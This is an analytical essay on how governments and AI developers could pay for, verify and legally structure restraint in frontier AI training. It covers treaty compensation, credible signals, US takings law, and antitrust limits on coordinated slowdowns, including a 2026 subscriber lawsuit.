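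The Agreed Framework suggests a way to choose among these options. North Korea burned the oil it received, and its suppliers could stop the next shipment, but a finished reactor would have stayed in the country. A provider can similarly cut off internet access to an AI model the day an inspector finds a violation, while chips would stay with the recipient, as would any chips it bought with money. A cautious payer should therefore prefer to provide access. The recipient will fear that the provider could cut it off for reasons unrelated to AI. It may ask for chips on its own soil, or for so much access that losing it later would matter less.

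### Compensation in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement relies mainly on conditional access. Its members, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level many existing models exceed, and require approval for those above 10²². They would also restrict research into better methods. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a facility open to inspectors.

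Articles II to XV of the draft provide for no payments between states. Members could still make, buy and use AI chips under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Scher and colleagues describe this as a positive incentive to join. But a country that could buy chips freely before the agreement only avoids a loss by joining, so for that country the incentive is closer to a threat than to a payment. The draft also allows for sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against anyone who tries to build superintelligence.

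Leaving would be expensive too. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and then remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The rules on chipmaking equipment are stricter than those on chips because a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

Chip owners fare somewhat better than states. Governments "may offer compensation" to people who move their chips into monitored facilities, for example by buying them or subsidising the electricity. Scher and colleagues expect this to be most useful for clusters of roughly 16 to 100 chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, buying a 100-chip cluster would cost about $3 million.

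The largest data centres would generally stay where they are, under private ownership, and could still run existing models. Their owners would lose the right to train better ones, and the draft's compensation programme would not pay for that, even though a frontier developer's lost position was by far the largest part of the price estimated earlier. MIRI argues that governments that understood the danger would act for their own safety. If so, they would need little payment from one another, but their companies and investors would still resist.

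### Showing that a country is holding back

A state that stopped development, whether or not it was paid to, would have to convince its rivals that it had really stopped. Research on credible promises helps, although most of it concerns other kinds of promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use "restraint" to mean that promise and do not address forgoing the development of such AI.

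Their main tool is the costly signal, an action whose drawbacks would deter a country that did not mean what it said. One version is for a country to arrange to be worse off if it later breaks its word. A public promise does this if voters or allies punish a leader who breaks it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain.

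They also explain why such signals weaken as the stakes rise. Suppose a country would forfeit $50 billion by breaking its promise. An aggressive government that values dominance at $500 billion will make the same promise as a peaceful one, then break it once it has the lead and accept the loss. Rivals therefore cannot tell from the promise which kind of government they face. Even a sincere government cannot vouch for its successor, or be sure that the temptation of so much power will not change its own aims. A partial signal may still be enough, because rivals who are unsure whether dominance is possible need less reassurance.

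A country's promise not to train new models should be easier to believe than a promise not to misuse them, because others could check that it was not acquiring overwhelming power instead of having to trust it with that power. Inspectors could look at what its chips were being used for that week. But as the last section explained, the time left to respond to cheating shrinks as chip stocks grow, so inspection alone may become too slow.

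A stronger signal would make it physically difficult to resume. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to do this. The United States and China could each install switches that would permanently shut down the other's large clusters. They could make chips that stop working unless several countries renew a licence. Or they could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. Each arrangement works like the bond described earlier, but with hardware as the deposit instead of cash. Hardware is the better deposit if AI might make today's sums of money look small. However, a hostile government or a hacker might use the shutdown switches while everyone was complying.

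### Who would pay whom

Between the United States and China, the answer depends on the limit they choose. If Chinese developers have 1 unit of compute and American ones 16, the ratio cited earlier, four possible deals look like this:

| Limit | America gives up | China gives up | American advantage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 16 to 1 |
| Each side halves its compute | 8 | 0.5 | 16 to 1 |
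| Neither may exceed 4 units | 12 | 0 | 4 to 1 |
| Neither may exceed 1 unit | 15 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

If both countries halve their compute, America keeps its advantage and China gives up some of its chance to catch up, so China has the stronger claim to compensation. Under an equal cap, America gives up almost everything, while China gives up little or nothing. MIRI's draft has the same effect, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would cede America's technological lead.

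It is hard to imagine China paying for that. Its government would have to compensate American shareholders for losing a race that it wanted them to lose, and a few weeks of restraint by a single company could cost tens of billions of dollars. The United States would also be selling its lead to the country it most fears will overtake it. A government that believed its lead was worth the dangers of racing would want more than a rival could plausibly offer, and without that belief it would have its own reasons to slow down.

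An American payment to China is only slightly easier to imagine. Congress was reluctant to fund fuel oil for North Korea at about $50 million a year, and China would want far more. The money might also buy little restraint. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, much of the payment would reward restraint that China was already showing, and the offer would give its leaders a reason to appear keener to race. Chinese developers also rely on American advances, so an American slowdown would slow them somewhat even without a payment.

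The two governments might also disagree about how much a pause is worth. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may judge differently who is ahead. An American official who thinks China is two months behind and a Chinese official who thinks it is a year behind will put very different prices on the same pause.

The two countries are therefore more likely to exchange restraint for restraint, with side payments to even out the terms. The United States could relax its limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres in return for inspections. China wants this access, and the United States could grant it at little financial cost and withdraw it quickly. The arrangement would be safe only if inspectors could confirm that Chinese companies were using the chips to serve customers.

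Payment suits countries that are further behind much better than it suits the leaders. A country with little chance of building the best model gives up little by promising not to try, so it would accept a small payment. Access to advanced AI could be worth more to it than its own weaker programme, and the leader can provide that access without paying the full cost of developing the model again. The leaders have nobody ahead of them who could offer them such access.

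The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, worked similarly. From the early 1990s, richer countries paid into a fund that covered the extra costs to poorer countries of giving up the chemicals. The richer countries had to give up the chemicals too, so they were not paying poorer countries to leave the market to them.

Restraint by a country far behind in AI is also worth less to the payer at first, but its value rises once the leaders stop. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China agreed to halt but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Payments to other countries could extend the halt beyond that point. They would work best with countries that mainly want to use AI. A government that wants its own frontier model for military reasons, or because it does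 not trust foreign suppliers, may turn down any offer of access.

By the autumn of 2026, the United States and China had agreed only to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Neither the channel nor the talks limit AI training, so there is no restraint for either government to pay for. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to an agreement, in which secure channels between officials come in the second stage and negotiations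 over a ban on large training runs begin in the third.

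## Who must be paid and who may not be: property and competition law

A government has to bargain with other governments, but it can order its own companies to stop. Whether it should then pay them depends on who held the right to begin with. If a developer has the right to train whatever model it likes, the public has to pay for its restraint, but if the public has a right to be safe from that model, the developer has to bear the cost of stopping.

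Ronald Coase, a British economist, analysed this choice in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). One of his examples was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Letting the cattle roam harms the farmer, but restraining them harms the rancher, so the law has to protect one or the other. Coase argued that if the two can bargain at no cost, the herd will end up the same size whichever of them the law protects, and the law will only determine who pays.

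Suppose a training run would earn a developer $10 billion, and the public would pay $15 billion to avoid the danger it creates. If the developer has the right to proceed, the public can offer it $12 billion to stop, which leaves both better off. If the public has the right to safety, the developer would have to offer at least $15 billion for permission, which is more than the run would earn, so the run doesn't happen in that case either.

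Coase stressed that bargaining in the real world takes time and money. Hundreds of millions of people cannot negotiate with a developer, and each would rather let the others pay. Who holds the right at the start also affects what people can insist on. A family with $50,000 cannot pay more than that to escape a danger, but if it has a right to safety, it can refuse an offer of $1 million to accept the same danger. A public with a right to safety might therefore block a training run that it could not otherwise afford to stop.

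### Who should bear the cost

Environmental policy usually gives the right to the public. Under the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD adopted in 1972, polluters pay for the measures governments require to keep the environment in an acceptable state. One of the OECD's aims was to stop countries from distorting trade by subsidising their own industries' clean-up. Applied to AI, the principle would make developers pay for audits, security and any delay that safety requires.

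The case for applying it is that the danger falls largely on people who never agreed to the risk. Several chief executives of AI companies have warned of catastrophe, and paying their companies to hold back would reward them for creating the threat.

Developers can answer that they built data centres and signed contracts while the law allowed large training runs. Their shareholders would bear most of the cost of a slowdown that would benefit everyone. Developers can also dispute the comparison with pollution, because an inspector can measure a factory's smoke, while nobody can show in advance that a particular training run would do harm.

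Paying may also be the only way to get a law passed. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament granted £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The money went to the wrongdoers, but it helped get the law past their allies in Parliament.

Governments can raise the money from the industry instead of from taxpayers. In 2004 Congress ended the quota system for American tobacco and promised quota holders and growers about $10 billion, which it raised from tobacco manufacturers and importers. A levy on AI compute could fund restraint payments in the same way. The whole industry would bear the cost, and the companies that gave up the most would receive compensation.

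### When the Constitution requires payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". A developer seeking compensation for an ordered pause would first have to identify the property it had lost. Chips and data centres clearly count. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count too, which would probably cover a model's weights. But in a 1999 case about another constitutional protection for property, the Court said that the activity of making a profit is not property in the ordinary sense. The developer might therefore get nothing for falling behind its rivals, a loss that made up $15 billion of the $17.9 billion price estimated earlier.

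A court would next ask whether the government had seized the property or forced the owner to let other people onto it. Either normally requires payment, so an order to hand over chips would be expensive. It is less clear whether the government would have to pay for ordering a company to admit inspectors. In 2021 the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it also said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally don't count as takings. This exception would probably cover a rule requiring AI companies to admit auditors.

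When the government restricts how owners use their property rather than seizing it, they have an automatic claim to compensation only if the property has no value left. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina in 1986, and two years later a state law stopped him from building houses on them. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a state must pay for such a total loss unless older property or nuisance law already barred the construction. An AI developer that could still sell access to its existing models would be far from suffering a total loss.

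For smaller losses, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the restriction costs the owner, how far it upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government has taken. In that case, the owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above the station, and a tenant had agreed to pay at least $3 million a year once it was built. The city refused permission because the station was a landmark. The Court ruled for the city because the owner could still run the station at a reasonable profit and could transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites, much as farmers in Calvert County can.

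In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners challenged a 32-month ban on nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe, which a planning agency had imposed in the early 1980s while it prepared a plan. They argued that the agency automatically owed them money because they had suffered a total loss for those 32 months. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because land recovers its value once building can resume. It told courts to weigh the *Penn Central* factors instead, though it suggested that they be especially sceptical of a moratorium lasting more than a year.

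No court has applied any of these cases to an AI pause. A developer would probably lose on the cost to the owner. A six-week delay priced at $17.9 billion would cost a $1.5 trillion company about 1.2% of its value, and the Court in *Penn Central* cited rulings in which owners had lost 75% or more and received nothing. The developer would try to have the court measure the loss against the delayed model alone. It would also have a good reply to *Tahoe-Sierra*. Owners in that case waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, so the 32-month moratorium was a modest part of the wait. A frontier model, however, may lead the market for only a few months, and the chips that train it soon become outdated.

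It is harder to predict how courts would apply the other two factors. Developers invested when American law let them train large models, but several of their chief executives have publicly asked for federal limits and would have difficulty claiming that they didn't expect any. Courts also tend to accept general rules against a danger more readily than measures that make a few owners bear a burden for everyone's benefit, so a law that named three companies would be open to challenge on that ground.

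The closest precedent may be the War Production Board's order of October 1942, which told nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers could move to more useful jobs. The order stayed in force until mid-1945. The owners demanded compensation, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1958 because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. A law that moved chips from research to serving customers would have a similar purpose, but courts allow governments unusual freedom in wartime.

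Congress could therefore probably impose a short pause without compensating developers. An order to destroy chips or delete a model's weights would give the owner a stronger claim to compensation. If that reading is right, paying for a short pause would be a political choice, and the threat of an order without compensation would limit what developers could demand, as it did for owners of German coal plants.

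### Drug makers that paid rivals to wait

Companies can also pay one another for restraint, as American drug makers did for years. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a patented drug can claim that the patent is invalid or does not cover its product. The maker of the original drug usually sues. In some settlements, it paid the generic company to stay off the market until a set date.

Suppose a drug earns its maker $100 million a year. If a generic competitor entered the market, the original maker would earn $30 million, the competitor would earn $10 million, and customers would save the other $60 million. The original maker would pay up to $70 million a year to keep the competitor out, and the competitor would accept anything above $10 million. Any payment between those amounts benefits both companies, and their combined gain is the $60 million that customers would have saved.

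The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice, estimated in 2010 that these deals cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. Settlements with a payment kept generics off the market nearly 17 months longer on average than settlements without one.

*FTC v. Actavis* (2013) concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel sold by Solvay. Actavis agreed not to sell its generic version until August 2015, 65 months before Solvay's patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to doctors. Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for the promotion, but the FTC said that the promotion was worth little and that Solvay was paying Actavis to delay its generic.

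Lower courts had dismissed the case because the delay did not outlast the patent. The Supreme Court revived it by five votes to three but refused to presume that all such payments are illegal. It told courts to apply the rule of reason, which means weighing a deal's harm to competition against its benefits. A large payment is suspicious unless the companies can explain it, for example by the legal costs they saved or the services one of them provided.

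### What developers could promise each other

AI developers probably couldn't rely on even that much tolerance. The Court weighed Solvay's deal under the rule of reason partly because a valid patent would have entitled Solvay to exclude its rivals, and no developer has a patent on frontier AI.

*Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990) is a better guide. It involved two companies that taught bar exam courses. One agreed to stop competing in Georgia, and the other paid it $100 per student plus 40% of revenue above $350 per student. The price of the course soon rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court held that the agreement was illegal on its face, so the companies could not defend it by pointing to benefits. If one AI developer paid another to postpone a model, a court would probably view it as the same kind of deal. Two developers that promised each other to slow down would face nearly as much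 legal risk, because each would be holding back in exchange for the other doing the same.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies competition law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their plan, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause, and other developers would pause work on similar models. If each company decided for itself, there would be no agreement to prosecute, but a company that paused alone would achieve little. A formal agreement could be automatically illegal because it would limit output. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

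The terms that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for leaving, would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Safety would be a weak defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

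### Subscribers sue

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in federal court in Northern California on 18 September 2026, seeking to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026).

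Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a deal, and American courts require facts that make an actual agreement plausible. OpenAI's pause in August also suggests it had its own reasons to slow down. The plaintiffs reply that the talks began months earlier and point to the July statement signed by senior staff at several companies.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company that slows down alone, or to companies that ask the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would hurt competitors. Developers could therefore ask Congress together for a paid scheme with much less risk than by arranging one among themselves.

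SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked an arbitration clause, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to separate the company. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had made any agreement.

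### Safe harbours and the government's position

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already cooperate on safety more than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. According to Legal 500, his law firm, Vinson & Elkins, considers it lawful to run joint safety tests and share information about threats, but thinks a pact to slow innovation would have only fragile support even under the rule of reason.

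The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an existing safe harbour, guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. Holland & Knight say it protects pacing only partially. The act would cover a joint laboratory for alignment research, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a pause would.

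Official guidance offers less protection than a statute. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors contained safe harbours, but the Biden administration withdrew them, which ITIF regretted in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The general safe harbour covered only collaborations with up to 20% of a market, so the leading AI companies might not have qualified. The agencies are working on new guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Private plaintiffs could still sue over conduct that the new guidance approved, though a court might find the guidance persuasive.

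*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

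The government has been unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave his personal opinion that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for work on safety, and offered to meet any company with a specific concern. His department has considered new guidance. The heads of both agencies under President Biden also opposed an exemption. Legal 500 notes that the voluntary accord Trump signed with several AI companies on 29 September gave them no immunity.

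### The cartel objection

Critics of pacing say a coordinated slowdown would be a cartel, whatever its members believed about safety. In an NPR report carried by WKAR, Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most compute, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, said that when the leaders lock up a market, smaller companies can only sell themselves to one of them or go out of business.

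The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that AI companies also have a financial motive for a joint slowdown. The race forces them to spend heavily on training, and slowing down together would let them spend less without the fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. The article compares the audits Amodei wants to the published freight rates that railway cartels once lobbied for, which exposed any member that secretly undercut the others. It also questions the auditors' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

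The savings might be small at first, because the companies have already committed to much of their compute spending. But the charge fits the earlier finding that each developer loses far less when its rivals stop too. If the leaders would profit from slowing down together, their reserve price is below zero, and a government should charge them for permission instead of paying them.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a condition of this kind for a narrower exemption. Companies could cooperate against security threats, such as the theft of their models, if they regularly released capable, independently tested models that anyone could download and modify. This would give smaller companies more to build on. But if companies had to release such models in exchange for permission to slow down together, the releases would help rivals outside the agreement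 catch up, and nobody could recall a model that later proved dangerous.

Supporters of regulation can reply that a public scheme differs from a cartel, whose members choose how much to hold back and keep the profits. Under a law or a public contract, an official body could set the limit, publish the terms and choose the auditors, and any developer could take part. Felstead notes that a company obeying a binding law is plainly not conspiring with its competitors.

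But government involvement alone is not enough. In 1933 Congress let American industries draft their own codes of competition and exempted them from antitrust law. Two years later the Supreme Court struck the system down, partly because Congress had handed over lawmaking power without setting clear standards. A scheme in which the leading developers wrote the limits and an agency merely approved them would deserve the same criticism.

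Openness also has a drawback. The limit would have to cover smaller developers to keep the restricted work from shifting to them, and this would preserve the leaders' advantage. A payer could compensate smaller companies for accepting the limit, but money would not give them the chance to overtake the leaders.

### The legal form of a public scheme

A federal scheme would need an act of Congress that provided the money, chose an agency to spend it and set standards for the limit. Each developer would sign a contract with the agency on published terms. The agency and its auditors would receive the developers' research plans and compute records, which rivals should not see.

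The act would also have to address the condition that no contract takes effect until every developer has signed, which makes joint restraint cheaper. Developers could still be accused of conspiracy even if each signed a separate contract. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted the same terms from a cinema chain, knowing that it had approached the others. Congress should therefore expressly protect the linked contracts from federal, state and private antitrust suits. The protection should cover only the restraint that the contracts require, so that it would not shield developers who used their meetings to discuss prices, and it should end when the contracts do.

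The Defense Production Act might allow AI companies to agree to hold back development under existing law. The act, which Congress must renew periodically, gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. Governments have normally used it to increase supply, so using it to restrain AI development would be untested. The act also does not by itself fund restraint payments.

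A state could try its own scheme. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited sales of raisins to support their price, because the Sherman Act does not forbid restraints that a state itself imposes. Later rulings require a clear state policy and active official supervision when private companies carry out the restraint. But a developer could move its training to another state, and Congress could override the scheme.

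The contracts should also say that payment for one period does not give a developer a permanent right to train, or a right to payment for later limits. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking promises to savings banks after Congress changed the accounting rules their deals depended on. Without a clear term like this, a developer could argue that a later ban broke its contract and cite the earlier payments as evidence that the government had recognised a right to proceed. American immunity would not protect a developer from European competition law, so a scheme meant to slow development worldwide might need clearance there too.
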